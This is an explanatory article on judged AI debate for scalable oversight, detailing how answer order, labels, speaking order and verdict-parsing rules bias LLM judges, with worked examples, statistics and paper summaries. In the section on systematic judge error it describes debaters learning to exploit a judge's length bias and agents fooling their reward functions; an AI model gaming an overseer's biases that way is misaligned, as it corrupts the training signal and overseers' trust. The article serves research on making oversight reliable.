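# How presentation format and turn structure affect AI judges of debates

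## What a judged debate is and what the judge sees

In AI research, debate is a method for deciding between answers that are hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks an answer. The judge can be a person, but researchers often use another large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that reads a prompt and writes a reply. Things that have no bearing on the right answer can sway an LLM judge: which answer its prompt lists first, who speaks last, the length and style of each side's arguments, and whether the judge has already given an answer.

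Judged debate comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts debate among the primary approaches to that problem. Usually, two equally capable debaters argue before a judge who is at some disadvantage to them, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) follows this arrangement. Researchers create the disadvantage by appointing a weaker model as judge or by withholding a text that the debaters have read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge debates on mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld science-fiction stories from human judges in *Debate Helps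 Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) withheld texts from both human and language-model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

A person facing a decision can take the verdict as advice. Developers can also use it as a reward in training, making a model more likely to produce whatever won. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the work on scalable oversight aims at such training signals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label rewards, in which a weak judge, helped by a critic's argument, decides whether a stronger model's answer deserves credit.

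### The original argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a zero-sum game for training AI agents. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge names the winner. The full reason for an answer is usually a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single branch of it. For example, if one agent proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the first may object that a passport for Bali would not arrive in time, and the second may reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to hear about beaches or temperatures, because each agent has picked the objection it expects to be most damaging. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting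 a lie. If the claim holds, an agent defending a falsehood faces an opponent able to show the flaw, and agents that practise against copies of themselves should move towards honest argument because it wins.

An analogy from complexity theory supports the idea. It treats the judge as a function H(q, x, y) with limited computing power, which reads a question q, a statement x from the first debater and a reply y from the second, and returns yes or no. The first debater wins if there is some x for which H returns yes whatever the reply, or ∃x∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds a quantifier. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), while H alone settles only problems solvable in polynomial time. The theorem guarantees that someone can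 construct a suitable H for each such problem, but not that a particular person or language model is one. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the human habit of grading an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that misleading arguments let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. A judge that leans towards whichever answer comes second is also unsuitable, because its output depends on something outside the argument.

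### A sample debate

Take an invented case. A ferry called the *Halcyon* turned back to harbour one morning, and the question is why. The debaters have the ship's log and the judge does not. According to the log, the crew met fog at 09:10, slowed down at 09:14 and kept going. A passenger collapsed at 09:40, and at 09:44 the ferry turned round. The designer assigns the fog to one debater and the illness, which is the right answer, to the other. Each writes two speeches of at most 40 words. The judge then receives this prompt:

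> You are judging a debate about a ship's log that both debaters have read and you have not. A passage followed by "(verified)" matches the log word for word. Do not rely on any other quotation.
>
> Question: Why did the ferry *Halcyon* turn back?
> Answer A: There was fog in the strait.
> Answer B: A passenger fell ill.
> Debater A defends answer A, and Debater B defends answer B.
>
> Round 1. Debater A wrote: "The log reports 'dense fog across the strait' (verified). A ferry full of people does not enter a shipping lane when its crew cannot see." Debater B wrote: "A passenger collapsed at 09:40. The next entry, four minutes later, reads '09:44, course reversed for harbour' (verified)."
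>
> Round 2. Debater A wrote: "The entry my opponent quotes does not say why the ferry turned back. The log does record fog, which endangered everyone aboard." Debater B wrote: "Fog was not the reason, because the ferry had already met the fog and sailed on: '09:14, speed reduced, course held' (verified)."
>
> Weigh the arguments, then finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B".

A judge that follows the evidence writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with its verdict, B. The ferry held its course in the fog and turned just after the collapse. The evidence has a gap because Debater B never quoted the entry about the passenger, but Debater A did not press the point. If the verdict is used as a reward, Debater B gets 1 and Debater A gets 0.

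Here the designer assigned the sides, so one debater had to defend a falsehood. In the 2018 game, by contrast, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. all assign the sides in their main experiments. Kenton et al. also examined an open variant, where one debater defends the answer its model would have given without a debate and the other defends the opposite answer.

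### The designer's choices

The designer could just as well have listed the illness first, and could have named the sides 1 and 2, Alice and Bob, or after the models behind them. In the sample, the fog is listed first and labelled A, and its defender speaks first in each round, so Debater B speaks last. If a judge favours B, any of these could be the reason. In their non-interactive debates, Khan and colleagues kept the letters and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts, so that no speech would mention them and the same transcript could go to the judge again with the sides exchanged (a swap test). Kenton and colleagues told the judge in its prompt that the order of the answers was random and should not influence its choice.

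The order in which debaters speak is separate from the order in which their speeches appear on the page. The sample uses simultaneous turns, so Debater A had not seen the entry for 09:14 when it wrote its second speech and could not answer it. If the turns had been sequential and Debater A had spoken second, it could have replied that a captain slows down before deciding to turn. That reply might have made a false answer more convincing, or at least made a true one less clear. With sequential turns, one side always gives a final speech that the other cannot rebut. Irving and colleagues saw this asymmetry in their own game and named simultaneous moves as one remedy. Simultaneous turns give both debaters the same information, but their speeches still appear one after the other in the transcript, so a judge that favours the last speech it reads can do so under either arrangement.

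The number of rounds can be fixed in advance or left to the judge. Michael and colleagues left it to the judge but penalized each extra round. Their judges were scored by log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. An extra round offsets its penalty if it raises p from 0.80 to about 0.83. A rushed or impatient judge may stop before a good rebuttal arrives, so the stopping rule also determines which speech comes last.

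A length limit keeps one side from winning just by writing more, and it keeps the amount of reading equal between protocols. Quotations give a judge who lacks the source some evidence to rely on. In the system of Khan and colleagues, a program removes punctuation and capitalization from each quotation, looks for an exact match in the story, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. This check shows that the words appear in the story, but not that they matter or that the debater has left out nothing important. For example, "dense fog across the strait" is a genuine quotation used to support the wrong answer.

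Finally, the designer decides when the judge must answer. In the sample, it answers once, at the end. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities before any argument and again after each round, and showed these to the debaters, who could then aim their next speeches at the judge's doubts. Irving and colleagues had suggested polling the judge during the debate to find out whether its opinion settles or swings toward whoever spoke last. Either way, the judge's final verdict is partly a decision about whether to abandon its earlier answer.

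The three protocols that recur most in this literature made the following choices.

| Choice | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | People | People and LLMs | LLMs |
| Labels | Debaters A and B | Debaters A and B, answers A and B | Alice and Bob, answers 1 and 2 |
| Turns | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | Simultaneous | Simultaneous by default, sequential in a variant |
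| Rounds | Until the judge stops | Three | Three by default |
| Limit per speech | 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotation | 150 words | A word limit in the debater's prompt |
| Quotations | Highlighted if verbatim | Verified or unverified | Verified or unverified, where a source text exists |
| Judge's answers | Before the debate and after every round | At the end | At the end |

Khan and colleagues also ran an interactive version, in which the judge may put questions to the debaters after each round.

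### Consultancy and group debate

Michael and colleagues devised a comparison called consultancy to find out what an opponent adds. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random, while the judge asks questions. They see it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this training teaches the model to sound truthful. Consultancy exposes this problem by having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant is allowed to write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge reads the same amount in both protocols. There is no opponent who could get the last word, but the judge's prompt still lists the two answers in some order, so position bias can still affect the verdict.

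Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak standard for comparison, because a consultant that is wrong half the time gives the judge little help. They also include a comparison in which the judge answers the question alone.

In group debate, unlike judged debate, the participants have no assigned sides to defend and there is no outside judge. This line of work begins with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Du and colleagues. In the procedure that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, several models each answer a question, then each reads the others' latest responses and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer wins. The three officers of the *Halcyon* would be holding a group debate if they each wrote down why the ferry turned back, compared notes twice and then voted. Any influence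 of order or of earlier answers would act on the officers, who are both the speakers and the voters.

Published work often calls both "multi-agent debate". *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares several methods under that name. In one, three models exchange solutions for two rounds. In another, an "angel" proposes a solution, a "devil" attacks it and offers a different one, and a judge picks between them or calls for another round. The second is a judged debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) is harder to classify. Its debaters have assigned answers and a separate judge, but they are also instructed to seek the truth together and adopt the other side's valid points. To interpret a finding about "debate", readers therefore need to know who decided the outcome and whether the speakers had sides.

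### Random and systematic error in a judge

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in three debates out of ten, at random. The side arguing for the truth then earns an average reward of 0.7 and the other side 0.3. Any single reward may mislead, but over thousands of debates the random errors average out and training still pushes towards the truth, only more slowly. Irving and colleagues make the related point that models learning directly from a supervisor's answers can go beyond the supervisor only by removing unsystematic errors.

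Suppose a second judge also errs three times in ten, but always in debates where the false side wrote more. It starts out as accurate as the first judge, but its error rate rises during training as debaters with false answers learn to write more. An error rate measured before training therefore no longer holds. More data does not help, since it only teaches the debaters more precisely what the judge favors. It was already well known in 2018 that agents learn to fool their reward functions, and Irving and colleagues mention this problem when they discuss the danger of training systems to be convincing.

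A debater can choose how much it writes but not the position in which it is listed. If the designer randomizes position for every debate, a judge's bias towards the second answer helps each side equally often and mostly adds noise. The bias becomes systematic when position is correlated with something else. For example, if one model always proposes an answer and another always criticises it, the judge may see the two roles in the same order every time, and the bias then always favours the same role.

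The damage to single decisions is smaller but similar in kind. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for biased human judges, including asking several judges and taking the majority. This can cancel out independent mistakes, but it helps much less when the judges are copies of one model reading the same prompt, because they are likely to share the same bias.

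## Measuring the effect of order and format

A researcher can test whether a verdict depends on order by changing only the order and comparing the verdicts. The same approach works for labels, length and style.

### Balanced designs

A balanced design separates the effects of listing position, letter and speaking order, which coincide in the *Halcyon* debate. The right answer is listed first in half of the debates and second in the other half, and its defender speaks first in half of each group. This gives four kinds of debate, or eight if the letters vary too.

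Tossing a coin to decide which answer comes first in each debate balances the order only on average, so in 100 debates the right answer could easily come first 58 times. Judging every debate in both orders is better, because each debate is then compared with itself and a batch of easy questions cannot favour one order.

Studies also need to control for which answer each debater defends, since some answers are easier to defend than others. Khan and colleagues measure a debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. They have the two debaters swap answers and average the win rates from both assignments.

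Another order effect arises when an evaluator puts many items into one prompt to save tokens. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. The model accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting one. For ranking items, Li and Ding recommend a Williams square, a set of orders in which every item occupies each place equally often and directly follows every other item equally often. Judging each debate in a fresh conversation avoids the problem but requires repeating the instructions every time.

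### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge that picks A the first time should pick B the second time, because the answer it preferred has moved. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) writes this condition as J(q, x, y) = −J(q, y, x), where J is the verdict on question q with answer x listed before answer y. The share of pairs that violate it is the inconsistency rate, or flip rate. If ties are allowed, a tie should remain a tie after the swap. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges violated these rules in 31.4% of cases on average.

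Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders, with these results:

| Result over the two orders | Debates | What the judge picked |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50 | The right answer in either position |
| Wrong both times | 10 | The wrong answer in either position |
| Right only with the correct answer first | 30 | The first-listed answer both times |
| Right only with the correct answer second | 10 | The second-listed answer both times |

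The judge is right in 50 + 30 = 80 debates (80%) when the correct answer comes first and in 50 + 10 = 60 (60%) when it comes second. The accuracy gap is therefore 20 points, and the average accuracy is 70%. The judge picks the same answer in both orders in 50 + 10 = 60 debates, so its verdict consistency is 60% and its flip rate is 40%.

The gap can be zero even when the flip rate is high, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, accuracy would have been 70% in both orders, but the verdict would still have changed with the order in 40 debates. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1-mini. The first-listed response won a majority on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with chance, but tests on individual questions found a significant position effect on 24 of them. Consistency also differs from accuracy, since the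 ten debates that the judge got wrong in both orders count as consistent.

Papers report the same bias on several scales. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts that go to the first position. In the example, the first position receives 60 verdicts from the consistent debates and 60 from the 30 debates where the judge picked it twice, for a total of 120 out of 200, so the bias is 0.10. When there are two possible verdicts and every debate is judged in both orders, this figure is always half the accuracy gap. Kenton and colleagues report the average position of the chosen answer, which is 1.5 for an unbiased judge and 1.4 in the example.

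How researchers record the flips also matters. The swap table in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) has separate columns for flips towards the first answer and towards the second. Other researchers, including Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) for their baseline in *TrustJudge*, record every flip as a tie. The example would then yield 50 correct verdicts, 10 wrong ones and 40 ties, without showing the split between 30 and 10.

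Whether a verdict flips also depends on how close it was to the borderline. If a judge's probability for an answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45 after the swap, the verdict flips, but if it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a shift four times as large, the verdict stands. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) therefore measures the mean absolute difference between the judgments in the two orders, and also the mean squared difference, which gives large shifts more weight.

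### McNemar's test on the flips

An imbalance of 30 to 10 could in principle be luck. McNemar's test checks this using only the flips, because a debate with the same result in both orders does not favour either order. If order made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 40 flips would split roughly 20 and 20. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

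(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.

Under the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, a value of 10 or more has a probability of about 0.0016. An exact version of the test, which treats the flips as coin tosses, gives about 0.002 here and is safer when there are few flips. With three flips in one direction and one in the other, the ratio would be the same but the statistic would be only 1, which could easily occur by chance.

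With enough debates, even a one-point gap becomes statistically significant, so a report should also give the gap's margin of error. For paired verdicts, the standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of debates. In the example of 100 debates, this is √36 / 100, or 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32 points, which is enough to detect the bias but not to measure it precisely.

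### A model with separate terms for truth and position

A logistic model can estimate several influences at once. Let P be the probability that the judge picks the first-listed answer, and let t be +1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The simplest version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β + τt.

The left side is the log-odds of picking the first answer. The coefficient β measures the pull of the first position, and τ measures the pull of the truth. In the example, the judge picks the first-listed answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. This gives two equations:

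- β + τ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39
- β − τ = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

Half their sum is β = 0.49, and half their difference is τ = 0.90. If neither side had the better case, the truth term would be zero and the judge would pick the first answer about 62% of the time.

If the correct answer always came first, we would have only the first equation, and any β and τ that add up to 1.39 would fit it. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for judges that may also declare a tie. The log-odds from both orders are enough to separate preference from position bias, which a single order confounds, and the tie term cancels out. Most judges return a letter, not a probability, so in practice the estimate relies on many debates.

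Researchers can add terms for speaking order, length or style to a statistical model of the verdicts. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes terms for the difference in length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own family of models. It also shows that leaving out the position term distorts the other estimates, even in a balanced design. When the responses are close in quality, the estimated effect of quality shrinks to about 1 − D² times its true size, where D is the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second when both responses are equally good.

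In the example, D is 0.24 and the factor is 0.94. Using only the average accuracy of 70% gives ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 instead of 0.90. This underestimate is small, but for a judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, the estimate is only about 36% of the true value. Such a judge seems unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, but it may do so quite well once we account for its bias. For example, adding the position term raised the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67.

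Two verdicts on the same debate also share its difficulty, which the simple model ignores. A mixed model accounts for this by adding a term for each item. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses one to analyze 100,668 altered prompts covering 972 items, and finds that about 17% of the remaining variance lies between items. In the worked example, the simple model estimates that the odds of a right verdict are (80/20) / (60/40) = 2.67 times as high when the correct answer comes first. Counting only the debates whose verdict flips gives 30/10 = 3. The simple model's figure is lower because it averages over debates of different difficulty, while the flips compare each debate with itself.

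### Switch rates after a prior answer

The swap test does not cover a judge that has already given an answer. For such a judge, the relevant count is how often it abandons its prior answer, and this requires two rates:

- The switch rate for right prior answers is the number of right answers the judge abandons, divided by the number of right prior answers.
- The switch rate for wrong prior answers is the number of wrong answers it abandons, divided by the number of wrong prior answers.

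The rate at which the judge abandons wrong answers, minus the rate at which it abandons right ones, measures how well its switching follows the truth. A positive difference means the judge is more likely to give up an answer when it is wrong.

Suppose a judge starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. After reading the debates, it abandons 6 of the right answers (10%) and 20 of the wrong ones (50%). The difference between these switch rates is 40 points, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%. A second judge with the same starting answers abandons 30% of each kind. It loses 18 right answers and gains 12, so its accuracy falls to 54%. The overall switch rates, 26% and 30%, hardly distinguish the two judges.

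The difference between the two rates is also not sufficient by itself. It is zero both for the second judge, which switches too easily, and for a judge that never switches. The results should therefore include both rates and the prior accuracy. If p is the prior accuracy, r the switch rate for right answers and w the rate for wrong ones, the change in accuracy is (1 − p)w − pr. A judge that begins at 90% can lose accuracy even if w is several times r, because it has far more right answers to lose.

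Question difficulty complicates the comparison between right and wrong prior answers, because wrong ones tend to come from harder questions, where the arguments may also be harder to follow. One solution is to tell the judge that it gave a randomly chosen answer, so that right and wrong prior answers cover similar questions. Another group of judges should read the same debates without any prior answer. Otherwise, a low switch rate might only mean that the arguments favoured the answer the judge already had.

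Li and Ding's model includes a term for the judge's previous verdict, but that verdict is on a different item in the same prompt, so the term measures carry-over between items rather than attachment to an answer.

### Re-listing and rerunning a debate

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both tested two orders, but in different ways. Khan et al. kept each finished debate and swapped the sides in the judge's prompt. Because the arguments stay the same, a different verdict can come only from the new arrangement or from randomness in the judge. Kenton et al. generated a new debate for the reversed order, so the judge reads different speeches, and a changed verdict may instead mean that one side argued better the second time.

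The distinction matters even more with sequential turns. If the *Halcyon* debaters swap places and the judge now picks fog as the answer, it may be reacting to the new listing position, to who spoke last, or to a stronger argument. Rerunning the debate measures the combined effect, which is useful for choosing between protocols but does not measure the judge's bias.

Re-listing the two speeches of a round in reverse order works in a debate with simultaneous turns, since neither speech replies to the other. In a sequential debate, it would put a rebuttal before the speech it rebuts. The researcher can instead reverse only the list of answers at the top of the prompt, but this does not test the effect of speech order.

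A fuller experiment combines both methods. The debaters argue each question twice, swapping who speaks first, and the judge reads each debate twice, once with each order of answers. If the judgments of a single debate differ between the two answer orders, the difference comes from the judge. Any remaining difference between the two debates comes from what the speakers wrote, who spoke last and chance variation in the speeches. Estimating the chance variation requires several debates for each speaking order.

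### Flips from sampling noise

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A judge that finds two cases equally strong may therefore change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. The researcher measures this by running the same order again. Suppose the judge in the worked example changes 15 of 100 verdicts on a repeat. The 40 flips in the swap test are then 25 more than expected from randomness alone.

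Noise lowers consistency but tends not to create an accuracy gap, because random flips go in both directions equally often. The accuracy gap and McNemar's test are therefore more reliable than the flip rate for identifying a directional bias.

Noise alone cannot explain a very high flip rate. If a judge favours one answer with probability p regardless of its position, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed across a panel of judges from four model families, and rejects independent noise on this ground. If ties are possible, the maximum is two thirds, which is still below the 76.2% inconsistency that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

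Repeatability alone is not evidence of fairness, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times at temperature 0 and disabled the storage of earlier replies so that each run was new. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but also the largest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192.

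*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) also found that many errors persist when the same judge is sampled again. The audit sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority verdict, using four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 adversarial pairs of responses, the errors in repeated Qwen3 verdicts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Taking the majority of five verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Because the errors are so stable, sampling noise can explain only a small part of the verdict changes seen when the order is swapped.

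### Correct answers that always come first

Kenton and colleagues report, citing private communication, that Khan and colleagues' single-order setting always put the correct answer first. In that setting, the judge in the worked example would score 80%, though its average over both orders is 70%. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%, while a judge biased toward the second answer would score below its average over both orders. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in their main evaluations of language-model judges by running both orders, and Kenton and colleagues avoided it by randomizing the answers' positions.

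Comparisons between protocols can be misleading for the same reason. If the correct answer always comes first, and a judge favours the first answer more strongly after reading a debate than when it answers alone, the debate will seem to improve its accuracy. A stronger preference for the second answer after the debate would make the debate seem to reduce accuracy.

Norman and colleagues describe the same flaw in RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses in which the correct label is always A. They expected the flaw to invalidate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often the judge and the benchmark use each label. When the correct label is always A, both equal the share of A verdicts, so kappa is zero no matter how good the judge is. After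 they randomized the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

### Unreadable verdicts

The program that extracts verdicts from a judge's replies needs a rule for what to record when a reply doesn't end with a clear "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". In one experiment of the July 2026 audit, two judge models discussed pairs of LLMBar responses for up to three rounds of rebuttal. If a verdict was unreadable, the program recorded it as "A" in the first round and kept the model's previous verdict in later rounds.

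The first rule can produce results that look like position bias. Suppose an unbiased judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 20 are unreadable and the other 80 split evenly. The program counts the unreadable verdicts as A, so it records 60 for A and 40 for B, the same imbalance as in the worked example. In a swap test, if the replies in both orders are unreadable, the program records "A" twice and counts a flip towards the first answer.

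The second rule can make a judge seem more committed to its prior answer than it is. If a judge would switch in 50% of cases but one reply in five is unreadable, the recorded switch rate is only 40%.

Either rule can also change the apparent benefit of discussion. When Qwen3-1.7B was paired with the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. Some of this gain could be real persuasion, but if many of the first verdicts were unreadable, accuracy could also have risen because later replies were easier to read. Yang and colleagues cannot tell how much each contributed, because their program did not save the raw replies or mark the unreadable ones. They treat the result as suggestive and recommend that researchers publish the raw outputs, the verdict of every round, the share of readable replies and the rule for handling the rest.

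A related error comes from a common shortcut, in which an evaluator compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply instead of letting it write the reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, forcing a choice returned whichever response came first. The shortcut changed measured position bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not expose the error. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge begins with a verdict.

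### Judges that accept whatever is proposed

When a judge has to decide whether a single proposed answer is correct, plain accuracy can be misleading, because a capable proposer is usually right and a judge can score well by always agreeing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 for this reason. For each class, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

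TP is the number of items the judge correctly assigns to a class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to that class, and FN is the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one.

Suppose 70 of 100 proposed answers are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is right 70 times, and so is a judge that accepts 50 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones.

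| | Accepts everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The first judge would be useless as a source of rewards because it rewards every wrong answer. This failure shows up in macro-F1 but not in accuracy. Macro-F1 still depends on how many proposals are correct, so comparisons between protocols should use the same questions and answers.

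The choice of measure affects the findings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines five pairings of debater and judge, and in three of them debate improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. In those three, the F1 score for incorrect answers rose by 21 to 25 points, but the score for correct answers rose by only 4 to 7. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as they did under consultancy.

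## The order of answers and speakers, and the names of the sides

Researchers often use "position bias" for three influences that coincide in many prompts. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the list (listing position), because its defender speaks last (speaking order), or because of the letter, number or word that stands for it (label). In the *Halcyon* prompt, any of the three could lead a judge to the right answer.

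### Changing one feature at a time

To test the effect of listing position, the designer swaps the two lines that state the answers, so that "Answer B: A passenger fell ill" appears above "Answer A: There was fog in the strait". The designer also puts "Answer: B" before "Answer: A" in the final instruction. Each answer keeps its letter, and the speeches don't change.

To test the effect of the labels, the designer swaps A and B throughout the prompt. The fog is still listed first and its defender still speaks first, but the fog is now labeled B.

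The *Halcyon* debaters wrote simultaneously, so the designer can change the speaking order by printing Debater B's speech above Debater A's in each round. If the debaters had taken turns, the designer would have to rerun the debate, and the speeches would differ. *When Order Matters* (2026) likewise distinguishes the order of information in a fixed text from a speaking order that changes what later speakers respond to.

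| Version of the prompt | Order of the list | Label of the fog | Last speech on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fog, illness | A | For the illness |
| List reversed | Illness, fog | A | For the illness |
| Labels exchanged | Fog, illness | B | For the illness |
| Speeches reversed | Fog, illness | A | For the fog |
| Full swap | Illness, fog | B | For the fog |

The full swap changes everything at once, so if the verdict changes, the designer can't tell which feature was responsible. It can also miss biases that cancel out. Suppose a judge favours the letter A and also favours the last speech. In the original prompt, the first bias helps the fog and the second helps the illness, and a full swap reverses this. If the two biases are equally strong, the judge gives the same verdict both times and passes the swap test despite having two biases.

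### Debates from debate.org

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested the three influences separately. Its judges were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced them, so the results are out of date, but the design is still instructive.

The debates came from debate.org, a website where people argued for a motion (Pro) or against it (Con) in alternating speeches and readers voted on the winner. One was about whether an atheist can account for morality. Such questions have no answer key, so a verdict counts as "correct" here if it matches the readers' vote. Liu and colleagues used debates of three to five rounds in which one side led by more than two votes. The debates averaged about 1,575 words.

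Con won between 55% and 63% of these debates, depending on the number of rounds, and had the last speech in about 78% of them. Always picking the last speaker as the winner matches the readers' verdict 67.5% of the time. On an ordinary sample, a judge biased toward the last speaker would therefore look more accurate than it is. To avoid this, the researchers assembled a balanced set of 1,300 debates, with 325 for each combination of who spoke last and who won, so that the last speaker won half of them.

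The judge read the whole debate, with a label before each speech, and then an instruction that named the two labels and explained what each meant. To test the effect of listing position, the researchers changed only the order of the labels in that instruction. They always named Con second in one run and shuffled the order in another.

With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5's verdict differed between the two runs in 111 debates. Con won 86 of these only in the run that always named it second, and 25 only in the shuffled run. For GPT-4, the counts were 54 and 6. Shuffling leaves Con second about half the time, so the order changed in only about 650 debates. Naming Con second instead of first therefore raised its win rate by roughly 9 percentage points with GPT-3.5 (a net 61 of 650) and 7 with GPT-4 (a net 48 of 650). With the labels P and C, the same calculation gives about 29 points for GPT-3.5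 and 5 for GPT-4. Both models favoured the side named second with all four pairs of labels the researchers tried. This was unexpected for GPT-4, because earlier work on comparing single answers had found that it favoured the first.

### Letters, numbers and words

To test whether labels affect the verdict, Liu and colleagues swapped them between the two sides, shuffled their order in the instruction, and counted the verdicts that switched sides with a label. For example, if the judge picks Con when Con is labeled B and Pro when Pro is labeled B, its verdict has followed the letter.

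| Labels exchanged | Verdicts that followed a label, GPT-3.5 | Verdicts that followed a label, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 178 for B, 59 for A | 36 for B, 4 for A |
| 1 and −1 | 556 for −1, 33 for 1 | 166 for −1, 11 for 1 |
| P and C | 166 for P, 99 for C | 134 for C, 6 for P |
| Pro and Con | 298 for Con, 147 for Pro | 581 for Con, 6 for Pro |

With the numbers, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 589 of 1,300 debates, or 45%, although every argument stayed the same. The last row is harder to interpret because the side arguing for the motion is named "Con". The speeches contradict that name, so the judge may simply have been confused about which side was which.

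A preference for B over A could come from the letters' order in the alphabet or from how people use them, for instance to rank a first and a second choice. To find out which, the researchers tried M and N, which are also neighbours in the alphabet but do not usually stand for a ranking. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between them, which suggests that the preference for B comes from how people use A and B.

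Labels also affected accuracy on an ordinary sample of 1,500 debates. GPT-3.5 agreed with the readers 82.0% of the time with A and B, but only 72.1% with 1 and −1. GPT-4 did best with 1 and −1, at 86.2%, and worst with Pro and Con, at 79.7%. However, Con won about 60% of these debates, so a moderate lean towards whatever label stands for Con can raise a judge's accuracy without improving its judgment.

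### The side that ends the debate

To measure last-speaker bias, Liu and colleagues compared debates in which Pro spoke last with debates in which Con spoke last, always naming Pro first in the instruction. A judge that always agreed with the readers would give Pro half the verdicts in both groups.

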